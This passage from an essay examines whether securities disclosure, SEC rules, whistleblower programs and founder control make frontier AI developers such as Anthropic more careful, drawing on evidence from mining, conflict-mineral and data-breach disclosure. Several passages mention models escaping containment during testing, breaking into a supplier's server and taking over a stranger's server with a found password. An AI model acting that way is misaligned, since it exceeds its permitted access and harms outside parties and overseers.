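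Rijo notes that Anthropic's charter and bylaws are Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 of its registration statement. A shareholder considering a lawsuit should start with them. Delaware companies commonly require shareholders to bring Securities Act claims in federal court. This practice does not prevent class actions, and the state's Supreme Court approved it in 2020.

### Whether a bad test result reaches the people who sign

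All these cases become easier if the executives knew the truth. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the act, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify with every quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, the report is not materially misleading, and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls. They must sign a separate certification covering the financial results. An executive who knowingly signs a false one can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if they did so willfully.

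The certification makes executives responsible for their company's disclosure controls, which cover more than financial information, but it does not require them to know everything. SpaceX's executives had to certify the company's controls with its first quarterly report in August 2026.

Outside auditors check a narrower system, the controls over financial reporting, which prevent errors such as recording a server purchase twice. Newly listed companies get a grace period. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*, a very large company needs an auditor's opinion on these controls once it has reported for 12 months and filed one annual report. Anthropic could therefore call itself a "non-accelerated filer" on the cover of its prospectus for the largest offering in history. For Anthropic and SpaceX, the first opinion should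 come in early 2028, with their annual reports for 2027.

That could change. *Cleary Discusses SEC's Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the SEC proposed in May 2026 to give every newly public company, whatever its size, five years before an auditor must give an opinion on its controls. On that timetable, the first opinion on Anthropic's controls would come in early 2032. Auditors would still examine its accounts every year.

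Even an early audit opinion would reveal little about safety. The SolarWinds judge held that accounting controls do not include cybersecurity controls, and controls for containing a model seem even further from accounting. Disclosure controls should catch a bad test result, but no auditor has to check them. The White House wants developers to hire outside auditors, who might examine these controls, depending on the standards it sets.

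Two earlier SEC cases show how information can fail to reach the people who decide what to disclose. In 2019 a journalist told First American, a title insurance company, that its website exposed customers' documents. The company issued a public statement and filed a Form 8-K, but the executives responsible for them did not know that its security staff had found the flaw months earlier and not fixed it. First American paid about $488,000 in 2021. In 2023 the game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million, partly because it had no system for collecting employees' complaints of workplace misconduct and assessing whether investors needed to know about them.

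A frontier developer could easily have First American's problem. Its safety team may report to a head of research, who decides whether to release a model, while the lawyers drafting the quarterly report deal mostly with the finance department. Many companies have a disclosure committee to connect the people who hold important information with those who draft the reports. The SEC recommends having such a committee but does not require it, and has no requirement that the committee include anyone who tests models.

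Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that Anthropic's filing identifies who can pause a release, and suggests that investors test whether those people would keep that authority if the company missed a revenue target. Investors could also ask whether those people must tell the disclosure committee what they found. Someone might have good reasons to approve a release after a troubling test, but the approval could happen without anybody considering whether the result made an earlier statement false.

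Tallow could fix much of this cheaply. It could require testers to tell a lawyer on the committee within a day whenever a model reaches an outside system, and have the head of testing review the risk factors each quarter. It could not send the committee every odd result from 1,200 tests, so it would need a threshold for reporting. Whoever applied that threshold would largely determine what the executives knew. SolarWinds had a scale for rating incidents, and the SEC alleged that SolarWinds staff had rated some too low. The judge dismissed that claim because mistakes in using a system do not by themselves prove that it was badly designed.

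### Employees who go to the SEC

An engineer whose warning doesn't meet the threshold can report it to the SEC. Under a program Congress created in 2010, people who provide original information can receive 10% to 30% of what the agency collects, and can stay anonymous if they act through a lawyer. If Tallow paid a $50 million fine, its engineer could get $5 million to $15 million.

The SEC pays awards only when the penalties exceed $1 million, so an informant in the Delphia, Global Predictions or Presto case would have received nothing. Staff at frontier developers also have unusually strong reasons to keep quiet. An engineer with $20 million in Tallow shares would lose $5 million, as much as the smallest award in the example, if the complaint became public and the share price fell by a quarter. The engineer would lose this money even if the SEC never brought a case.

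Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC did not need to show that the waiver had stopped anyone from reporting.

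In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's staff agreements. They said the agreements restricted criticism of the company without an exception for reports to the SEC, required OpenAI's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive whistleblower awards. They asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements and fine the company for each improper one.

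Two months earlier, journalists had revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Altman apologized, and OpenAI said it would not enforce the promises. It responded to the July complaint by saying its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC has not announced any action over the agreements. If the whistleblowers described them accurately, their terms closely resemble ones for which the SEC has fined other companies, and the SEC could bring a case without judging any model's safety.

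The SEC's program covers only possible violations of securities law. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has nothing to report to the SEC if the company has described the danger accurately to investors. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the authorities, but it does not pay them awards.

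## What shareholders can do with what they learn

An investor who reads about a danger in an accurate filing has no fraud claim, because nobody deceived them. They can sell their shares, vote against the people responsible, or use state law to demand the company's records and sue its directors. Founders control the vote at several listed developers, which weakens voting more than the other responses.

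### Selling

Selling protects the investor but takes no money from the company. When someone sells Anthropic shares on Nasdaq, another investor pays for them. Anthropic still has the roughly $117 billion it expected to keep from its offering and private sale, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

A lower share price hurts a company when it next needs to raise money. Suppose Tallow wants to raise $50 billion for computing. At $100 a share it has to issue 500 million new shares, but at $60 it has to issue about 833 million, which leaves the existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Employees who are partly paid in shares also lose money, and some may leave. Anthropic has enough cash for its first year of compute commitments, so its investors may not have this kind of leverage for some time.

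At an ordinary company, a low share price can also attract a buyer who replaces the managers. But founders with a majority of the votes can refuse any takeover offer.

Many investors can't easily sell. An index fund has to hold the companies in its index, so managers who dislike a filing can only vote or complain.

### What a vote is worth at Anthropic

Anthropic has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four. Shareholders elect the other three, but a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of that vote through a single Class F share. The same share lets the co-founders' company decide almost everything else shareholders vote on.

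Public investors own Class A shares, which have one vote each and together hold the remaining 49.9% of the vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so their share of the vote exceeds 50.1%. By Lichtenberg's figures, those shares are roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would not affect the Class F share.

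Public holders could decide a vote in two situations. If a majority of the founders can't agree how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also disappears once the company has had fewer than three of its founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, but the trust would still elect four, so the public would not control the board even if every founder left.

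Public shareholders do not choose the trustees either. Zinner reports that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely. At the time of the offering, one of the five seats was empty. The four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and the trustees' careers support his view.

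The trust also cannot directly stop a model's release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to act through the directors they elect, who can replace the chief executive.

It is less clear who can overrule the trust. Before the offering, a large enough majority of investors could end it and remove its directors. According to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried approved of this "kill switch" because it would discourage trustees from going too far. But Fried was speaking in June, before Anthropic disclosed the Class F share. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees receive a special class of shares that votes only on certain matters. If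 he is right, the people the trust is meant to supervise now have much of the power to overrule it.

### Control at the other developers

| Company | Who controls the vote | What outside shareholders can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly over half the votes | Little, unless the two disagree |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% | Nothing he opposes |
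| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with about 85% | Nothing he opposes |
| Anthropic | The founders' company, with 50.1%; the trust elects most directors | Little, unless the founders are deadlocked or leave |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Nobody; each share has one vote | Directors' elections and shareholder proposals |
| OpenAI (private) | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director | Not who sits on the board |

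Musk controls SpaceX's votes with about 42% of its equity, according to *效仿马斯克？Anthropic拟在IPO前为创始人锁定控制权* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. The report also says that Google and Meta gave their founders extra votes long before listing, so later private investors knew the terms when they bought shares. SpaceX waited until a few months before filing, and Anthropic waited even longer.

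Investors have shown little reluctance to buy shares in companies that give founders extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This doesn't prove that founder control improves a company, because successful founders may be better able to demand extra votes.

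The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Formally, this power is more direct than that of Anthropic's trust. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be overruling themselves. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

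### Asking for a vote on AI

Shareholders can put their own proposals to a vote under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, which requires a company to include a qualifying proposal in its proxy statement. A shareholder qualifies with $2,000 of shares held for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one. Someone who bought shares in Anthropic's offering therefore can't use the rule before November 2027. Most proposals are requests that the board may ignore even if they pass.

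Shareholders have filed many proposals about AI at the large technology companies. In 2024 they asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation, and the proposals received about 17% of the vote at Meta and 18% at Alphabet. A proposal that Amazon create a board committee on AI and human rights received about 10%. That December, about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on the risks of using improperly obtained data to train AI.

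These percentages are not directly comparable because Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, leaving at most 39% for other shareholders. If he voted against the proposal, the 17% in favor amounted to at least 43% of the other shareholders' votes. Meta's outside shareholders may therefore have supported their proposal more strongly than Microsoft's supported theirs, even though Meta's published figure was less than half as large. Companies must report vote counts under Item 5.07 of Form 8-K within four business days of the meeting, so anyone can repeat this calculation for later votes.

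Shareholder proposals like these may become much rarer. In November 2025 SEC staff stopped advising most companies that asked whether they could exclude a proposal, which left companies freer to decide for themselves. On 16 September 2026 the agency proposed to abolish the shareholder proposal rule, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026).

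In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the SEC says it aims to leave the role of shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, had already argued in October 2025 that Delaware law may give shareholders no right to bring non-binding proposals. If so, the federal rule creates a right that state law does not grant.

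The main objection is that without the rule, a shareholder might have to pay to send proxy materials to other shareholders, which few people with $25,000 of shares would do. State law could also set a much higher bar. Texas already lets listed companies require shareholders to own at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes to submit a proposal.

A second part of the plan would affect shareholders who raise a proposal at the meeting itself. Shareholders who don't attend usually authorize the company to vote on their behalf. The SEC would let companies cast those votes as they choose on more of the proposals that aren't in their proxy materials, although individual shareholders could opt out.

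The public had 60 days to comment after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register. The SEC's *Submit Comments on S7-2026-32* (2026) was still online on 18 November. The commissioners must vote again before they can abolish the rule.

Losing the shareholder proposal process would matter even at companies where proposals can't pass. At Meta, for example, a vote on a proposal is one of the few public measures of what shareholders other than Zuckerberg think about a particular danger.

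### Demanding records and suing directors

Founder control does much less to weaken a shareholder's rights in court. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, any shareholder with a proper purpose can ask to inspect a company's records. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs some credible evidence of it, and an incident disclosed in an SEC filing could be part of that evidence. Since 2025, the right has mostly been limited to formal documents, such as board minutes and papers prepared for directors, so it usually doesn't cover engineers' messages.

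Shareholders can still learn a lot from minutes. Suppose Tallow discloses that a model broke into a supplier's server, and a shareholder obtains three years of minutes in which the directors never discuss containment. The shareholder could use this to argue that the directors failed in their duty of oversight.

Delaware courts have recognized since the *Caremark* case of 1996 that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win lawsuits over this duty because they have to show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

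The most useful precedent for AI is *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a shareholder's case over contaminated ice cream. In 2015, three people died after eating Blue Bell Creameries products that contained listeria. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream. A similar case over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes ended in a $237.5 million settlement, which also required the company to add a director with aviation safety experience.

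Containing models is arguably as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. But oversight cases have mostly concerned directors who let a company break the law, and courts are reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act therefore help shareholders as well as regulators, because a board that ignores a legal duty to report safety incidents is in a weaker legal position than one that accepts a lawful risk.

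The law professors Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Such a committee would make it harder for a board to claim it had never heard of a problem, and its minutes would give shareholders something to inspect.

Suits over failed oversight are usually derivative, meaning the shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half the directors could not consider the request fairly. Anthropic's trust may make that harder to show, because four directors chosen by people with no financial stake will look more impartial to a judge than four chosen by the founders. At SpaceX, only holders of at least 3% of the shares can bring a derivative suit.

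### The duty to balance profit and mission

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

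ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explains that Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors had to accept, even if they thought he would run it badly. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the harm to the public against the price.

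The law gives directors great freedom in striking the balance. If they are informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will uphold any decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Anthropic's board could delay a model for a year because of its dangers, or release it because a less careful competitor would otherwise lead the market. A judge would probably accept either decision as serving the mission.

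Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, even though directors are also supposed to consider the interests of people whom a model injures. At a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, $2 million bought about 22,500 Anthropic shares, while 2% of the company was worth roughly $30 billion. Listing therefore made it possible for a small foundation that cares about AI safety to afford to bring a case, though courts would still judge directors' decisions by a lenient standard.

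### Two ways to read founder control

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Supporters can argue that this protects safety. If Anthropic held back a profitable model, its share price might fall and a hedge fund might campaign for new directors, but the founders could ignore the campaign.

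The opposing argument is that disclosure is supposed to give outsiders both a reason and a means to object. If a future annual report showed that Anthropic had halved its safety spending, the same Class F share would protect the founders from shareholders who wanted the spending restored. The trust could still intervene, but it isn't accountable to those shareholders.

Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, add that protecting a mission from investors can backfire. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could defend the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the license of its Israeli partner. After boycotts and heavy losses, Unilever overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 soon lost their seats. That example is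 weaker, since the later review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety.

Which reading is more convincing depends on what investors would do with more power. The break-ins by Anthropic's models did not deter investors from buying its shares, so there is little sign that investors would have pushed the company to slow down. On present evidence, founder control probably removes more pressure to grow than to be careful. It can't remove the pressure that comes from suppliers, because Anthropic has to pay them however its shareholders vote.

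## Testing whether disclosure changes what developers do

Researchers have had little chance to test whether securities disclosure makes a frontier developer more careful. SpaceX and Anthropic have been listed for only months or weeks, and the other listed developers belong to groups that were reporting to the SEC long before they built large models. The closest evidence comes from other industries where lawmakers suddenly required companies to publish unflattering information, and from studies of technology companies that went public.

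### Safety records in mining companies' filings

In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 people at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. The mine had received more than 600 safety citations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet (2016), a Columbia University news site. A West Virginia senator then added a provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress passed that summer. Mine owners that report to the SEC must now include their safety citations and injuries in annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a Form 8-K whenever they receive an "imminent danger order", issued for an especially serious hazard.

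The federal mine safety agency already published these records on its website, so the provision only repeated them in documents that investors read. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett used this in a 2017 study to isolate the effect of the filing itself. They compared mines whose owners did not report to the SEC with the mines of SEC-registered owners, of which there were 151 according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. A general crackdown after the explosion should have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

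Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that citations fell about 11% and injuries 13% at the reporting companies' mines, relative to other mines. Productivity fell 0.9%. Mine operators report their own injuries, so underreporting could explain part of that drop. The drop in citations is harder to dismiss, because inspectors write them and the researchers measured them per hour of inspection.

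Investors probably caused some of the change. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The median share price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, estimated that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value after such a filing.

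This is encouraging for anyone who wants developers to put safety results in their filings, even results already in their technical reports. Mining investors evidently overlooked public facts until those facts appeared in an SEC filing, and AI investors may likewise overlook safety results in a 200-page technical report.

But mining disclosures had advantages that AI disclosures lack. A government inspector decided what counted as a violation, and every mine owner had to report the same types of figures, which lawyers could not soften. AI developers choose which tests to run and how to describe the results. Mining injuries are also common enough for a manager to see the number fall, whereas the AI accidents that worry people most may happen once or never. The study therefore applies best to frequent, countable failures, such as models escaping containment during testing, and only if someone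 outside the company defines and checks the count.

The disclosure rule's effect was also small compared with that of a disaster. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* examines mines in the same state as a recent disaster. In the second year afterward, their accident rates were 18% to 80% lower and their productivity was 11% lower, a drop about twelve times as large as the one after the disclosure rule. The lost output was worth 2.51 times the estimated value of the added safety. A serious accident at one AI developer would probably change the others' behavior more than any filing would, but the cost might exceed the value of the added safety.

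### Conflict minerals

The same act also addresses harm much farther from the company. Companies that report to the SEC and use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold must investigate whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighboring country, where armed groups had funded themselves through mining. Congress hoped publicity would make companies buy elsewhere and deprive the groups of money. As with AI, the people at risk owned no shares, and the companies often did not know the facts they had to report.

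The first reports were due in 2014. Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, divided Africa into about 10,000 squares and compared mining areas with other areas, inside and outside the countries the rule covers. Conflicts in the covered mining areas fell by about 35% relative to the rest. Companies whose reports attracted more downloads were more likely to shift toward smelters that auditors had certified as conflict-free, which suggests they worried about their reputations.

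GAO, Congress's auditor, reached a less favorable conclusion. Its report *Conflict Minerals* (2024) found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and found that violence had spread around small gold mines. The SEC objected to parts of the analysis, but adjustments made in response did not materially change the findings. The results differ partly because the 35% figure covers large industrial mines in ten countries. But Baik and colleagues also studied small mines in eastern Congo, where they found less conflict near tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and weak evidence of more conflict near gold mines.

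Both studies therefore suggest that armed groups may have moved to gold, the mineral that is easiest to smuggle. Similarly, if investors punished AI developers for what happens in formal safety tests, developers could rely more on informal use inside the company, where nobody keeps a count, to learn about their models.

Investors and customers did not reliably punish companies for bad news either. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, classified the first three years of filings by how likely it seemed that a company's minerals had funded the conflict. Companies that disclosed a higher risk had better revenues and share returns than those that disclosed a lower risk. Maciá suggests that readers took the admission as a sign of honesty, or of a company that puts profit first. Few companies could trace all their suppliers, so a claim to be conflict-free was hard to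 believe.

That result may be the most relevant to AI. An investor who reads that a model found a password and took over a stranger's server may conclude that the model is unusually capable and its maker unusually frank, and either conclusion is a reason to buy. More encouragingly, in the conflict minerals data, revenues later rose at companies that a nonprofit had scored well for their procedures. Readers may respond more sensibly when someone they trust has read the filings for them.

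### Data breaches

A rule on reporting AI incidents might resemble the existing rules on reporting cyber incidents, which have a poor record of preventing incidents. Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law making companies notify people whose data they had lost. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, used the different starting dates to compare states with and without such a law. They found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and no lasting decrease in identity theft. Their estimates were precise enough that a large benefit should have been visible.

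Vaaler and Greenwood could count only breaches that became known, however. A law that brings hidden breaches to light raises the count, even if companies are becoming more secure. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, used share prices and found that investors demanded a lower return from companies after the laws passed. This is consistent with managers having reduced their companies' cyber risk, but it is less direct evidence than Vaaler and Greenwood's count of breaches, which the laws were supposed to reduce.

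Some companies seem to have responded to the laws by misreporting when they discovered breaches. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* (Lin and She, 2025) examines 250 breaches that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021. Insiders' share sales jumped in the ten days before the date the company said it discovered the breach, and unusual sales preceded 24% of the incidents. Insiders had no reason to sell ahead of a breach that nobody knew about, so some companies probably knew earlier than they said. Misreporting was more likely when the incident was severe, and less likely where the company had strong internal controls and faced a high risk of lawsuits.

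This would easily apply to a frontier developer, because most of its engineers own shares and the four-day deadline in Item 1.05 of Form 8-K starts only when the company itself decides that a cybersecurity incident is material.

Companies also time their disclosures. Schuetz and Foerderer estimated that releasing news of a breach alongside other big stories cut the median loss in market value from $347 million to $85 million, according to INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* (2022). Some managers may hold back bad news for as long as they can. In *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws* (2024), Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg found that the laws made sudden share-price crashes more likely, as one would expect if bad news piled up and then came out all at once.

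The SEC's own cyber incident rule, which took effect in December 2023, seems to have improved disclosure. According to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a doctoral thesis, companies now disclose breaches much sooner, and share prices react more strongly to an 8-K than to other notices of a breach. That matches the mining study. But the first filings have become shorter and less specific, and companies often avoid Item 1.05, the 8-K item designed for these incidents. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) identifies 309 filings about cyber incidents, of which only 48 used Item 1.05. Even after that item was introduced, about two thirds of such filings used a different one.

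The SEC also made companies describe each year how they manage cyber risk. University of Vaasa's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity* describes a study of 3,440 of these annual reports. Companies wrote new material, but share prices did not systematically respond and analysts did not discuss the subject more. In interviews, experts said the main effect was inside the companies, which had to document who was responsible for what and make the risk visible to senior managers. A similar rule for AI could help in the same way at a developer whose lawyers never hear about test results, even if no investor reads the filing.

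### What listing does to research and spending

A developer that goes public takes on new shareholders as well as reporting duties, and the shareholders may change its research more than the reporting does. These effects are hard to measure by comparing companies before and after they go public, because many do so just after a breakthrough, when their research would have slowed anyway.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared technology companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. A company might withdraw because its research was going badly, which would distort the comparison. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing to predict whether the company would withdraw. A falling index makes companies more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of any one company's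 research. In effect, the method compares companies that happened to file at good and bad times in the market.

Over the next five years, the companies that listed produced as many patents as the others, but their patents received about 40% fewer citations. In an earlier draft, Bernstein (2011) put the fall at 50%. Andrews (2013), in an account for Stanford's business school, adds that inventors became about 18% more likely to leave and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The newly listed companies made up for some of this by hiring and by buying other companies. Purchased patents came to almost a third of their portfolios.

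If frontier developers follow this pattern, they will do more research that improves existing products and less that might fail. This could slow the arrival of radically new abilities. It could also hurt safety, because research into why models deceive their testers may bring in no revenue for years and is easy to cut. Bernstein also found that newly listed companies produced more spin-offs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers who leave Anthropic with money from its offering could found private developers that report nothing to the public. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*).

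The effect may well be smaller at Anthropic and SpaceX. Patent quality fell less at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, which Bernstein took as a sign that stock market pressure was part of the cause. Founder control protects managers at both developers from this pressure far more than a chairmanship would. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, much of which developers keep secret or publish as papers.

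Another well-known study predicts that listed developers will spend less. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries, using more than 400,000 annual observations from 2001 to 2011. Private companies invested nearly twice as much, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, and responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities.

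The economists blame short-termism for the gap between how listed and private companies respond to investment opportunities. A manager who cuts investment can report a higher profit today, and investors who can't tell how much the company ought to invest may bid up the shares. If the economists are right, the gap should depend on how much a company's share price reacts to news about its profits. They found that listed and private companies responded equally where prices did not react, but that listed companies responded much less where prices reacted strongly.

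The large AI developers don't look like this. SpaceX spent about $5 billion more on equipment and buildings than analysts had expected in the quarter in which it listed, and Alphabet raised its spending forecast in April. The theory may still be right that managers do what raises the share price. That may mean protecting this year's profit at a car-parts maker, but it seems to mean growing at Anthropic, since Dina reports that the question for some investors on the first day of trading was growth, which had slowed sharply in the third quarter. A manager under that kind of short-term pressure would buy more computing power, release models sooner and spend less on whatever doesn't bring in customers.

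### Eighty-one billion dollars

Bernstein's draft describes a "financing" view of going public, under which companies innovate more because they can pay for it. The typical company in his data did not innovate more after going public. Frontier developers may be an exception, because much of their progress depends on buying computing power. Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, more than the compute commitments that fall due in its first year as a public company, while OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion privately.

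Before its public offering, Anthropic already had enough cash for the first year's commitments and had signed most of its contracts, so the acceleration cannot be attributed simply to the money it raised. Its suppliers may have signed more readily because they expected it to list, but nobody has shown this. The new money will matter more from late 2027, when the payments rise. By then Anthropic should also be able to sell more shares within days.

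Anthropic could perhaps have raised the same amount as a private company, but more slowly and on worse terms. Raising each round even a few months earlier speeds up a company whose main constraint is how soon it can get machines, so listing has probably made Anthropic faster on balance. To offset that, the reports that came with listing would have to make the company much more careful.

### The case for disclosure as a lever

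Supporters of disclosure can point out that a listing gives outsiders audited annual accounts instead of leaks. The executives who certify the periodic reports risk prison if they knowingly certify a false one, so they have a personal reason to ask engineers what went wrong last quarter.

The share price adds a second incentive. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. If an accident cut the price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper within hours. A private company's valuation changes only when somebody negotiates a new one, and its managers may have repaired the damage by then. Investors who know the risks can also charge a careless developer more for new capital. This argument holds only if investors notice safety news, and the mining study shows that they sometimes do.

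Sceptics reply that the share price is the wrong measure, because investors bear only part of the harm an accident causes. Economists call the rest an externality, meaning harm that falls on people outside the transaction. Limited liability makes the problem worse by capping shareholders' losses at their stake.

### A precaution that shareholders would refuse

In this example, Tallow is now listed and worth $400 billion. It has a new model ready and estimates a 1% chance that it will cause a terrible accident. A better containment system would reduce the chance to 0.2%, but would take three months to build. The accident would do $2 trillion of damage. Lawsuits would take everything Tallow owns, so its shareholders would bear $400 billion and other people the remaining $1.6 trillion.

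The containment system lowers the probability by 0.8 percentage points. That is worth $16 billion to society (0.8% of $2 trillion) and $3.2 billion to the shareholders (0.8% of $400 billion). The right decision depends on how much profit the delay would cost, assuming for simplicity that nobody else gains or loses from it.

| Cost of the delay | Should shareholders want it? | Should society want it? |
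|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Yes, they gain $1.2 billion | Yes, it gains $14 billion |
| $6 billion | No, they lose $2.8 billion | Yes, it gains $10 billion |
| $20 billion | No, they lose $16.8 billion | No, it loses $4 billion |

When the delay costs $2 billion, disclosure gives Tallow's managers a reason to wait for the containment system. If investors know nothing about the danger, removing it will not raise the share price, and the delay looks like nothing but a $2 billion loss. Once investors know everything about the danger, the shares are worth $3.2 billion more with the system than without it.

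If the delay costs $6 billion, every shareholder could read an exact and honest account of the 1% risk, understand it completely and still want Tallow to launch. Shareholders' interests conflict with society's whenever a delay costs between $3.2 billion and $16 billion, and more information about the risk doesn't change that.

An index fund that owns shares in Tallow also owns shares in the banks, hospitals and power companies that the accident would damage. If half of the outside damage fell on other listed companies, investors who own the whole market would bear $1.2 trillion of the loss instead of $400 billion. The containment system would then be worth $9.6 billion to them, so they would want Tallow to accept a $6 billion delay. But founders who control the vote have most of their wealth in one company, so they would have less reason to accept the delay.

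Growth targets, however, discourage delay. Three months without a new model could turn a good quarter into a bad one, and analysts would compare that quarter with a rival's. Asker and colleagues found that listed companies responded especially weakly to investment opportunities if they habitually met or beat analysts' forecasts, or if short-term investors held many of their shares. Those companies are the most likely to treat the $6 billion as intolerable and to disregard the accident because it would fall in a later quarter.

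The rival may also be a private or foreign developer that tells investors nothing. If Tallow's customers switch to it during the delay, it can spend the revenue on its next model. If this raises the chance of an equally bad accident elsewhere by 0.3 percentage points, the benefit to society of Tallow's caution falls from $16 billion to $10 billion. An increase of 0.8 points would eliminate the benefit.

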